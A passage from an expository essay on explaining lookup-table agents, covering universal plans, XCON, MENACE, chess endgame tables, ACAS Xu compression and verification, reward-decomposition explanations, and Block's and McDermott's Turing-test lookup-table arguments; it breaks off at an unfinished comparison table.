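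One survey found that users understood trees more easily than rules, and that larger trees were sometimes harder to understand. But the trees were all simple, and conflicts between the models and what users already knew may have affected the ratings. Other work suggests that a model's shape matters as well as its size. A few long rules are harder to understand than a set of shorter rules with the same total length, and a rule gets harder to understand as it includes more variables.

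This is a problem for tables over percept sequences, because their rows get longer as well as more numerous. In the ten-step vacuum table, three quarters of the rows list ten percepts each. The studies don't establish a size at which readers fail, but we can tell from arithmetic that this table is too large. Someone who read one row per second would need 49 eight-hour days to finish it, and would have forgotten most of it by the end.

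### The dispute over universal plans

One way to shrink the table is to look up only the agent's current situation and ignore how it got there. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed this for robots in unpredictable surroundings and called the result a universal plan. A conventional planner works out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. A universal plan instead gives an action for every possible situation, and the robot consults it after each step, as *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains. In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. A fixed sequence of moves would soon go wrong, but a robot with an action for every arrangement could carry on from wherever the baby left the blocks.

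The lifetime *T* no longer matters for such a plan, but the number of situations does. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that this number alone makes the idea impractical. He imagined a robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot can freely combine its *a* primitive actions, each situation has 2ᵃ possible responses. The number of different universal plans is therefore 2ᵃ raised to the power 2ⁿ.

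A robot doesn't have to store its plan row by row, so Ginsberg also counted the electronic circuits that could compute a plan. He assumed a circuit has g logic gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g + a connections can start from any of g + n places, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. If this number is smaller than the number of plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates.

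For a robot whose only decision is whether to act, Ginsberg's formulas give about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30. Both figures are roughly 30 to 50 times smaller than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of sensors, but ten more sensors still make the circuit over 600 times larger. So for most plans, storing the table more cleverly would not help much. Settling for approximate actions would not help either, because even this yes-or-no decision needs an exponential number of gates.

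Ginsberg's best-known example was the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan for this task must cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written one, but only by giving the robot special sensors. One sensor reported how much of the word was already in place, and another reported which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg was unimpressed because the sensors did most of the planning.

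Ginsberg also thought Schoppers's example of the baby counted against universal plans. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a sensible person tries something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right choice may depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Ginsberg objected to working out a response to every situation in advance. He did not object to planning for all reasonably likely events, and he accepted that approximate plans could work well for fast tasks such as playing a video game.

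*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) published Ginsberg's article with replies from Schoppers and David Chapman, and Ginsberg's answer to them. Schoppers's defense over the years relied largely on the structure of planning problems. Chapman (1989) made a similar point in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions, so it would equally show that vision is impossible because a picture has too many pixels. Real tasks are not arbitrary, since many inputs never occur and an agent can treat many of the others alike.

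The two-square vacuum world illustrates the first of these points. It has eight possible starting positions, and each leads to exactly one history if clean squares stay clean and the agent follows the textbook's table. Over ten steps, the agent can use 74 of the table's 1,398,100 rows. A designer who relied on this could write only those rows in about 12 minutes, but the agent would have no entry to follow if someone dropped crumbs on a clean square. Schoppers wanted universal plans to handle this sort of accident.

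To show that an agent can treat many situations alike, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of blocks it sees. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. Its decision-making circuit has 152 gates and works with a visual system that can place a few markers on the scene:

1. Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, and then moves it right until it reaches the bottom of the rightmost stack. This is the stack to copy.
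2. It reads the label on the marked block and finds another block with the same label.
3. If there are other blocks on top of that one, it moves them to the table one at a time.
4. It adds the block to the copy and moves the first marker up to the next block.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the marker is above the top of the original stack.

Blockhead never records the labels of the blocks in the way, because it will put them on the table regardless. This makes a vast number of arrangements equivalent. Blockhead also keeps some information from one step to the next in the positions of its markers, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense cannot do.

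Chapman's figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the block-finding. Ginsberg had made the same complaint about Nilsson's sensors. Chapman answered that, apart from reading letters, Blockhead's visual abilities were general ones that people also have. He also admitted that the visual system was unrealistic because it read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's memory instead of from an image. He called the program and the problem trivial.

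Ginsberg was right about whether a robot could store an arbitrary plan, but useful plans are often far from arbitrary, as Chapman argued. The structure that can make a useful plan possible to store also helps a designer explain it. If someone asks why Blockhead put a block on the table, Chapman can answer that it was on top of one the program needed next, and this reason covers an enormous number of arrangements. A designer with a table of 10⁵⁶ rows could give the same reason for each row only if she already knew the rule behind them, and she would then be using the rule to explain the agent.

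### XCON: thousands of rules in daily use

The tables for chess and taxis are imaginary, but companies have had to maintain large collections of hand-written rules. One of the best known belonged to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold computers to customers' specifications. A typical system had around 90 components, related in complicated ways. After DEC failed to write a conventional program to configure these systems, John McDermott built an expert system called R1, later known as XCON, to do it.

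*R1* (McDermott, 1981) reports that DEC's manufacturing organization had used the R1 program regularly since January 1980 to configure computers. At each step the program "simply recognizes what to do", with little need to search through alternatives. Each rule pairs a situation with an action, as in a lookup table, but the action changes the program's record of the partly configured computer, and that record determines which rules apply next. As with MYCIN, explaining a finished configuration can therefore involve many rules.

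According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The first version delivered to DEC had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

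Some of this difficulty came from interactions between the rules. Before changing one, a programmer has to consider which others it might affect, which would not be a problem with 6,200 rows of a lookup table. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, by Yen, Juang and MacGregor, identifies another cause that would also apply to a table. In large rule-based systems, people usually do not specify clearly what each rule is for, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify.

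## Tables filled by learning or computation

Whoever wrote a rule for XCON had a purpose, even if nobody recorded it. Other tables have entries that no person chose. A designer sets up a procedure that fills the table, and the agent then only looks up answers. The entries may come from practice games, an exhaustive calculation or, in a thought experiment about conversation, a model of somebody's mind. The designer can describe the procedure completely, but she may not be able to give a reason for a particular entry that would be useful to a person.

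The examples below are all policy tables, or close to it. Like universal plans, they have an entry for each state of the environment, such as a position on a board.

### MENACE and its matchboxes

In the early 1960s, Donald Michie wanted to build a machine that could learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He had no ready access to a computer, so he made the machine from matchboxes and colored beads and called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. MENACE always moves first, and each box stands for one position in which it has to choose a square. Positions that are rotations or reflections of each other share a box. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, gives the number of boxes as 287. Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304: 1 for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth.

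Each color of bead stands for a square. The operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front gives the move. After the game, if MENACE lost, he takes away the bead that came out of each box. If it drew, he returns each bead to its box with one more of the same color, and if it won, with three more.

A box for the first move starts with four beads of each color, and the number falls to three, two and one for later moves. A single bead therefore makes more difference late in the game. Michie wanted this because the most recent choice is probably the most responsible for the result.

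Consider the box for the position in which MENACE has taken the center and the opponent has replied in the middle of the top row. Because of symmetry, MENACE has only four different moves: the top-left corner (white), the left edge (black), the bottom-left corner (amber) and the bottom edge (red). The box starts with three beads of each color, so each move has a 25 percent chance. Suppose the first four games that reach this position go as follows:

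| Game | Bead drawn | Result | White | Black | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Red | Draw | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | White | Loss | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Red | Win | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | Amber | Win | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Red now has a 39 percent chance and white 11 percent, even though red is the only one of the four moves that doesn't force a win. White wins because it threatens to complete a diagonal, so the opponent has to block in the bottom-right corner, and MENACE can then take the left edge, which threatens two lines at once. In game 2, MENACE played the good move but lost because of a later one. In game 3, it played the weak move and the opponent made a mistake.

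With a log of these games, Michie could have accounted for every bead in the box. He could also have justified the size of the rewards and the number of beads at the start. But neither account gives a reason for playing red. Red is the most likely move because it happened to turn out well twice, which answers "how come?" but not "what for?". Without the log, even red's history is uncertain, since seven red beads could also result from four draws, or from two wins and two losses.

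The four premises about lookup need some adjustment too. The position determines which box is used, but the bead is drawn at random, so a trace has to include which bead came out. No other box affects the draw itself, but the number of beads in this box depends on the results of earlier games, which moves from other boxes helped decide.

Brooks simulated MENACE against three kinds of opponent, for 4,000 games each. After training against a player who moved at random, MENACE won 86 percent of its games against that player but lost 72 percent against a perfect one. After training against the perfect player, it drew every game against that player but won only 38 percent against a third player, who moved at random a quarter of the time. When it had trained against the third player instead, it won 56 percent of those games. A correct explanation of a box therefore has to identify the opponents.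 It may also have to cover many games, because a machine could hold more than 35,000 beads by the end.

The simulation also shows how useful a general reason can be. Brooks tried a player with two rules: complete a row if possible, and otherwise block the opponent's row. It moved at random when neither applied. With no training, this player won 86 percent of its games against the random player and drew 82 percent against the perfect one. A person who understands the two rules can use them in any position, but MENACE has no concept of three in a row, so what one box gains from completing a diagonal doesn't carry over to another.

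### Chess endgames and backward analysis

MENACE's beads record luck as well as good play, but there is no luck in an endgame table for chess. Such a table covers every position with a given set of pieces. For each one it stores the result if both sides play perfectly, and usually the number of moves this takes. A computer fills the table by working backward from checkmate:

1. It generates every legal position with those pieces, once for each side to move.
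2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping count of the moves, until nothing changes. Any position still unmarked is a draw.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer must fill the smaller tables first. To choose a move, a chess program looks up the position that each legal move would produce and picks the best. Its choice therefore depends on a comparison between entries.

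The designer can justify every move the table gives in a winning position by saying that no other move forces mate sooner. The computer has proved this for every such position, while MYCIN's physicians had no comparable proof for many of their rules. If the table lists a position as mate in two, a chess player can confirm it by checking each of the opponent's replies. As the mate gets further away, the same justification becomes useless to a person, because even two sensible replies each time lead to over a million lines of play after 20 moves.

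Some forced wins are far longer than that. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to win. The complete tables for seven pieces, which cover more than 400 trillion positions, include a position in which mate takes 549 moves.

Strong players have had trouble even with much shorter wins. With a queen against a rook, the stronger side needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, and textbooks treated this as a routine win. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win this ending against a computer that defended from a table. He failed within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and succeeded on the last permitted move. The table's defense included moves that looked unnatural to humans, such as sending the rook away from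 its king.

For more than a century, experts also believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by reaching a certain setup in the corner. In 1983, Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops win in at most 66 moves. The table corrected the experts' mistake, but it didn't replace their false reason for calling the position a draw with a true one that was as easy to understand.

The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé found the moves in Stiller's longest wins incomprehensible, and thought a grandmaster would handle them no better than a beginner. In the second part of *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) addressed whether a person can follow what a machine has stored, under the name of the "human window".

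A designer still has to know what the table's values mean. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. After computers found wins that take longer than this, the chess authorities made exceptions for certain endings, but later dropped them. A table computed without the rule can therefore list a position as won when the defender could claim a draw. Anyone who knows how the computer filled the table can explain this without knowing anything about the position.

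### ACAS X and the best advice on average

Chess tables assume perfect information and a single goal, but the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that warn aircraft of possible collisions, has neither. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the ACAS Xu table was made.

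The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, along with a reward or cost. They wanted to avoid collisions but also to avoid needless alerts. A computer then used dynamic programming to calculate a score for every advisory in every state. The score is the immediate reward plus the average score of the states that may follow, assuming the best advisory from then on. Each state consists of seven quantities:

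- the distance to the other aircraft and its direction
- the other aircraft's heading
- the speeds of both aircraft
- the time until they are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

No one chose a turn for any particular encounter. The designers chose the model and the costs, and the entries followed from them.

Tracing an advisory also takes more than pointing to a row. Each entry contains five scores, which the system compares. Because its sensors are imperfect, it may consider several possible states and weight their scores by how likely each state is. Suppose the most likely state has a weight of 0.6 and scores of −10 for left and −12 for right. A second state, with a weight of 0.4, has scores of −20 for left and −10 for right. The weighted scores are −14 for left and −11.2 for right, so the system advises turning right, even though the row for the most likely state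 favors left.

The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by thinning it out in regions where the scores changed smoothly. The 600 million remaining numbers still needed more than 2 GB. Modern hardware could easily hold this, but certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something below 120 MB that would run on computers already in use.

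The team trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. At first its scores were nearly right, but its advice was often wrong because the best two advisories in a state can have very similar scores. It matched the table's turning advice in only 72 to 74 percent of cases. The team then penalized the network more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating the others, which raised the figure to 90 to 94 percent. The networks cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. In simulated encounters they also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which the team attributes to the network smoothing out the jumps between neighboring grid points.

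### Checking the networks and the table

Once a network has replaced the table, the designer can no longer point to stored scores, but she can try to prove general statements about the network. Researchers wrote ten such statements for the ACAS Xu networks and checked them on some of the networks using a verification method called Reluplex. They proved several of the ten. The complete system has 45 networks, and the proofs covered only a small subset of them, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*.

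Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables they imitate. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where no maneuver was needed, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states that required a turn. This agreement is much lower than Julian's team reported, though the two groups measured different networks. An average over all states would hide the low agreement on turns, because states that need no maneuver take up so much of the table.

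The team then compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams without losing any advice. A binary decision diagram is a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the input, with identical parts merged. ACAS Xu has five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states. (Julian's team counted 120 million states in total, so the two groups seem to have worked with different versions.) The diagrams reduced each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB.

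With exact diagrams, the team could check the ten properties against the tables. Six held wherever they applied, but the other four each failed in at least two tables. For every failure, the diagram gave a specific encounter as a counterexample, which also held in the original table. Some of these failures may lie in regions where nobody had checked the networks. Even so, they mean that a proof about a network may not hold for the table the network came from, and it isn't obvious that either should be the standard for judging the other. A property might fail because the table is wrong, or because the people who wrote the property did not foresee an encounter in which the table's advice is sensible.

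An eleventh property, which held in all five tables, is roughly that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is behind and heading the same way. A pilot could understand this reason, and it covers many entries at once. The diagrams also suggested that the time until loss of vertical separation influences the advice less than the other quantities do. No one had put either fact into the tables. Reading the diagrams would not help much, because together the five come to about 1.5 million lines of computer code.

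### Splitting a value by type of reward

The diagrams discard the scores and keep only the recommended actions. The scores matter for explanation because they let a designer compare the chosen action with an alternative. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, such a score is usually called a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-values of 14 for one action and 11 for another barely explain the choice between them, because they don't show what the extra three points are for.

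Reward decomposition can explain why an agent prefers one action to another, if the designer can divide the reward into meaningful types. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) keep a separate Q-value for each type, and these add up to the action's total Q-value. They then subtract one action's values from the other's, type by type, to show how much each type contributes to the preference.

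Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can reach a dirty room by two routes. The short one passes a staircase, and the robot has a 10 percent chance of falling down it before reaching the dirt. The designer awards 20 points for cleaning the room and deducts 50 for a fall. The designer also deducts points for battery use, 2 on the short route and 5 on the long one, and another point for noise on the long route because it passes a bedroom.

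| Type of reward | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| Falling | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Battery | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Noise | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | +3 |

The table entry is just "long route". The last column lists four reasons for and against it, which the owner can manage, but an agent with a dozen types of reward would produce a dozen. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages add up to 4 and the reduced risk of falling is worth 5, so that advantage is enough by itself. They also pick out the fewest disadvantages that make every chosen advantage necessary, which here is only the battery cost. The explanation is then that the robot takes the long route to avoid the stairs, even though this uses more battery.

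The designer can also check how much the robot's choice depends on her numbers. If the penalty for a fall is F points, the long route is better by 0.1F − 2 points, which is positive whenever F is above 20. Even if she had no good reason to set the penalty at 50, she can show that any other value above 20 would have led to the same choice.

These explanations are accurate only if the separate Q-values are. An earlier algorithm learned the values for each type of reward independently, as if the agent would always act to maximize that type. In one test, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an agent standing directly below a treasure and walking into a wall until time ran out. They traced the problem to the separate values for gold, which were learned as if the agent would later collect some, although its actual policy was to stay by the wall. An explanation based on those values would have described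 a plan the agent would not carry out. The team's preferred algorithm updates the values for every type as if the agent will take the action with the highest total value, and they proved that, for tables, this converges to the correct values.

Decomposition would suit ACAS X, whose designers wanted to avoid both collisions and unnecessary alerts. They would need to calculate and store a separate score for each, which would make an already oversized table larger. Decomposition would not help with chess endgames, where checkmate is the only goal.

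### Minimal sufficient explanations

Another approach is to tell the user what the action will probably lead to. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) write the value of a policy as a sum of terms, one for each rewarded outcome. Each term is the expected number of times the outcome will occur, multiplied by its reward. Their program sorts the terms by how much each contributes and keeps the fewest needed to prove that the action is better than every other, even if each omitted term takes its lowest possible reward.

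For the vacuum cleaner, the long route's total has to exceed 11 points. If the explanation mentions only that the robot won't fall, the program has to count the cleaning reward as zero, and the total is −6. Adding that the robot will clean the room raises the total to 14. The explanation therefore needs two positive reasons, where the first method needed one. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that Khan's stricter condition leads to longer explanations.

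Khan and colleagues tried their method on a program that advised computer science students on courses. Its transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 students, and the model had 117.4 million states. Even so, every explanation they generated needed only one or two terms. Explanations for a second program, which prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands, had 19 possible terms but never needed more than six. Explanations got longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

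One explanation was that a student should take two particular courses because this was likely to lead to completing six courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which was as high as for any other action. The program used the phrase about other actions whenever an action led the others by less than a factor of two. It may be accurate, but a student who preferred a different pair of courses would learn little from it.

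### What people made of the explanations

The team showed 37 students five recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisors. In 59 percent of cases, students said they could understand the program's explanation without further information, and in 71 percent they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations the program explained, and the explanation changed their minds on nine of these. The explanations could therefore persuade students, but the study did not test whether students could predict the program's next recommendation.

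Sixty-five percent of students found the advisors' explanations easier to understand than the program's. When asked which was most convincing, 57 percent chose having both kinds, 32 percent the advisors' alone and 11 percent the program's alone. Many wanted the advice to take account of their interests and career plans. The model did not include these, so they had no effect on the table's entries and no explanation of the table could have cited them. Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another, and the team extended the program to answer this.

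Evidence on reward decomposition is also encouraging but limited. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a study of non-experts, found that the method helped people understand an agent's behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this work that such explanations may help laypeople see how rewards influence decisions, but people need more before they can act on them. Researchers have since tended to combine the method with others. In the work reviewed by *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explanations based on expected outcomes describe future states (16 works) more often than rewards (10 works).

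One reason to describe outcomes is that a Q-value doesn't show when they will happen. If the designer doesn't discount later rewards, the robot's −5 for falling would be the same whether the stairs were a meter away or at the far end of the house. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) address this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes expected after it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner might find it more useful to know that the danger comes in the first few seconds than to know its exact value, since she could put a gate across the stairs.

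## A table that could hold a conversation

No one could build a table with a sensible reply to everything a person might type in an hour, but philosophers can imagine that one exists. They can then ask what difference it would make whether people wrote its entries, a program computed them, or chance produced them.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table that could hold a conversation to attack a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One might define intelligence as the capacity to pass, or more carefully as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block wanted to describe a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

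Block starts with every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. Programmers record the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine how one particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

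In another version, the programmers choose a single reply at each point, so the possible conversations form a tree. This machine is a table-driven agent. The judge's remarks are its percepts, and the remarks so far determine what it prints.

According to Block, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. If it prints a clever pun, the programmers might say that their colleague Jones thought of it. The lookup shows every step the machine took to produce the pun, but anyone who wants to know why the pun suits the conversation has to ask Jones, who wrote it with that conversation in mind.

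Block gives a similar example from chess. A man plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. If someone asks why he moved his knight, he can truthfully answer that the other grandmaster had just made the same move, but only that grandmaster knows what the move was for.

The obvious objection is that the machine is impossible. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, but he replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the machine as logically possible but physically impossible. In that case, passing the test might still be good evidence of intelligence in the actual world. The entry adds that there could be other, physically possible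 ways to imitate intelligence without having it.

### McDermott's ground rules

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is as unintelligent as it looks. (John McDermott, who built XCON, is a different person.) His reply depends on three ground rules:

1. The table must be exhaustive, with no shortcuts.
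2. Thinking beings must not have created it by acting out all the possible conversations.
3. Leaving conscious experience aside, it must remain possible that someone will develop an accurate computer model of a human mind.

Suppose the judge gives his name as Pradeep and asks for it later. An ordinary program would store the name and print it on request. An exhaustive table needs separate rows for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, combined with everything the judge might type in between. McDermott stresses this point because people tend to imagine something like ELIZA with a longer script. He thinks anyone who tried to make such a program good enough to pass would have to solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

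McDermott then estimates the size of the table. If the judge can type up to 500 characters per turn, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore limits the judge to 85 words per turn from a list of the 10,000 most common, plus a few invented words and punctuation marks. This leaves roughly 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. For comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than an atom.

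For a conversation with 50 turns, McDermott counts about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points at which the machine has to reply. But his figure of 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ over 50 turns, and he would need 10³⁵⁰ messages per turn to get the published total. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since a table of either size is far too large to exist.

A machine can keep track of a conversation's position in this tree with surprisingly little memory, since about 61,000 bits (less than 8 kilobytes) can distinguish 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ positions. The difficulty is getting from each position to the right next one, and McDermott points out that a diagram of the tree doesn't specify how the machine does this. The bits might be an arbitrary serial number, or they might encode beliefs, such as that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb and that she and Pradeep are discussing the weather. As with the calculator's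 square-root key, a machine that reasoned from such beliefs could follow exactly the same tree as one that looked up every reply.

### Actors with a delay

McDermott argues in small steps against a table written by people. He starts with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha and types replies to the judge during the conversation. Nobody would count this as a machine passing the test.

Suppose 10³⁶⁷ actors each receive a different possible opening message and record a reply before the judge types anything. The judge then gets the reply recorded for the message they actually type, so they are still talking to an actor, with a short delay. With 10⁷³⁴ actors, the team can stay two messages ahead of the judge, and with 10¹¹⁰¹, three. With enough actors, the team can finish the whole table before the conversation starts.

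McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so he concludes that the finished table only relays their thinking, which disqualifies it. He quotes Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that if a programmer writes the answers in advance, the judge is really trying to tell which of two sets of human answers came through a computer.

Block had anticipated the comparison with a relay. A two-way radio also produces sensible replies, but the person at the other end has to hear the questions. The machine's programmers never see what the judge types, so Block concluded that the machine has a capacity of its own that a radio lacks. McDermott's series does not settle whether Block was right, because many small steps can add up to a real difference, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

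Where one draws the line matters less for explanation. At every stage, the actor who wrote a reply had considered the messages that led to it and could say why Aunt Bertha would answer that way. That reason still exists after a delay, although the actor may forget it or die before anyone asks.

### Turning a mind into a table

If actors can't write the table, something else has to fill it. McDermott's answer is to start with a working computer model of Aunt Bertha, which his third rule allows. The model runs in a loop. It reads a message, works out a reply from its knowledge base (its stored beliefs), updates those beliefs and waits for the next message. He shows that a program could turn this loop into a table automatically:

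1. Add a clock that subtracts the time each exchange takes, so that the loop must end within an hour.
2. Replace the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible messages.
3. In each branch, the message and the starting beliefs are now known, so run the model's reasoning in advance and replace it with an instruction to print the result. If the reasoning calls for a random number, draw it now.
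4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next message, starting from the updated beliefs, until every branch runs out of time.
5. Rearrange the branches into a single list, in which each item gives the judge's messages so far and the reply to print.

Compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run, make similar changes on a much smaller scale. For example, they may write out several passes of a loop in full, which can make a program faster.

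A toy example shows how turning a program into a table removes the reasons for its replies. Suppose a program accepts only the names Pradeep, Fred and Michio, stores whichever one the judge types, and prints it when he asks for his name. One rule covers all three cases. The transformation replaces that rule with three rows, one for each name, and nothing in the table records that the reply is always the name the judge gave. The same happens to Aunt Bertha's beliefs. The original knowledge base states once that her husband is called Herb, and the transformation replaces it with a table in which "Herb" appears in an enormous number of rows.

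Since the replies never change, McDermott asks at what point in the process the program could stop being intelligent. He sees no plausible point, and concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table. This is unlikely to persuade Block. The transformation replaces the agent program while preserving the agent function, and Block argues that two machines can give the same replies and differ in intelligence.

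In the original model, the trace of a reply about Herb includes a belief about Aunt Bertha's husband, but in the finished table it includes only a row. This change happens in step 3, which does the reasoning before the conversation and keeps only the result.

That step is also hard to reconcile with the ban on acting out conversations. McDermott calls the transformation mindless, but it has to run Aunt Bertha's reasoning for every possible message. If the model has a mind, this looks a lot like having a thinking being act out every conversation. He could reply that the rule is meant to exclude outsiders whose thoughts the table relays, whereas the model is itself taking the test.

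### Asking the table to explain itself

The table can also answer when a judge asks why it gave a particular reply, since it has a row for every question. Suppose he asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702, and then to divide 40,803 by 203. Most people would take longer over the division, so McDermott has each row store both the characters to print and the times to print them. If the judge asks what took so long, the next row might contain "I was never any good at long division."

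Aunt Bertha's answer is natural, but it is not a correct trace. The program did no division during the conversation, and it paused because the row specified a pause. McDermott says the program has no state corresponding to a memory of looking up its replies, just as people have no memory of signals passing between parts of their brains. Aunt Bertha's answer might describe what an actor or a model did while the table was being made, but the judge could not tell from the answer whether it does.

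### Asking where the table came from

*GAZP vs. GLUT*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is mainly about where the table came from. A GLUT is a giant lookup table, and this one contains a response to everything that could happen to a human body. GAZP stands for the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, which is roughly that if you trace talk about consciousness back far enough, you generally find something conscious. Yudkowsky compares this to a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. A toy moves because someone wound its spring, the person had the energy to wind it because of food, and the food grew because the sun was shining.

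Yudkowsky applies the same method to improbability. Almost all possible tables contain gibberish, so one that talks like a person needs an explanation. Someone who found a copy of the textbook's table for the vacuum cleaner would also be right to suspect that it had not come about by chance. For three steps, that table has 84 rows with four possible actions in each, so there are 4⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰, ways to fill it.

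He says the obvious way to make a GLUT is to compute it from a detailed description of a human brain. The table would then be like a cellphone, which can produce a speech about consciousness because a conscious person is talking at the other end. He adds that the computation would create a vast number of people, some of them in extreme pain.

Suppose instead that someone fills a bin with every possible table and takes out one that behaves like a human. If a procedure chose the table for its humanlike behavior, Yudkowsky thinks the procedure is probably conscious and is the real source of the table's replies. If a philosopher insists that the choice was pure luck, Yudkowsky traces the improbability of that choice to the philosopher, who specified which table to imagine. But if such a table really came out by luck, he thinks it would not be conscious.

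Roland, one of the first readers to reply to *GAZP vs. GLUT*, had no problem with the idea of a conscious giant lookup table (GLUT). Another weakness in the argument is that philosophers may normally stipulate unlikely events, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Pointing to the philosopher explains why people are discussing this table rather than one full of gibberish, but within the story, luck is still the only explanation for how the rows got there.

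### One table, three origins

Three identical copies of the conversation table could have different origins. Actors could have written one, McDermott's transformation could have produced another, and the third could have come about by chance. In an example adapted from his paper, the judge types "It's so sunny today", and Aunt Bertha answers that the forecast was for rain. When the judge admits that he lied, all three tables print "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

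In each case, the trace of the lookup shows that the judge typed these two messages and the program found their row and printed its contents. The cases differ in how the joke got into the row and whether anyone had a reason for putting it there.

| Origin | How the joke got into the row | Whose reason it reflects |
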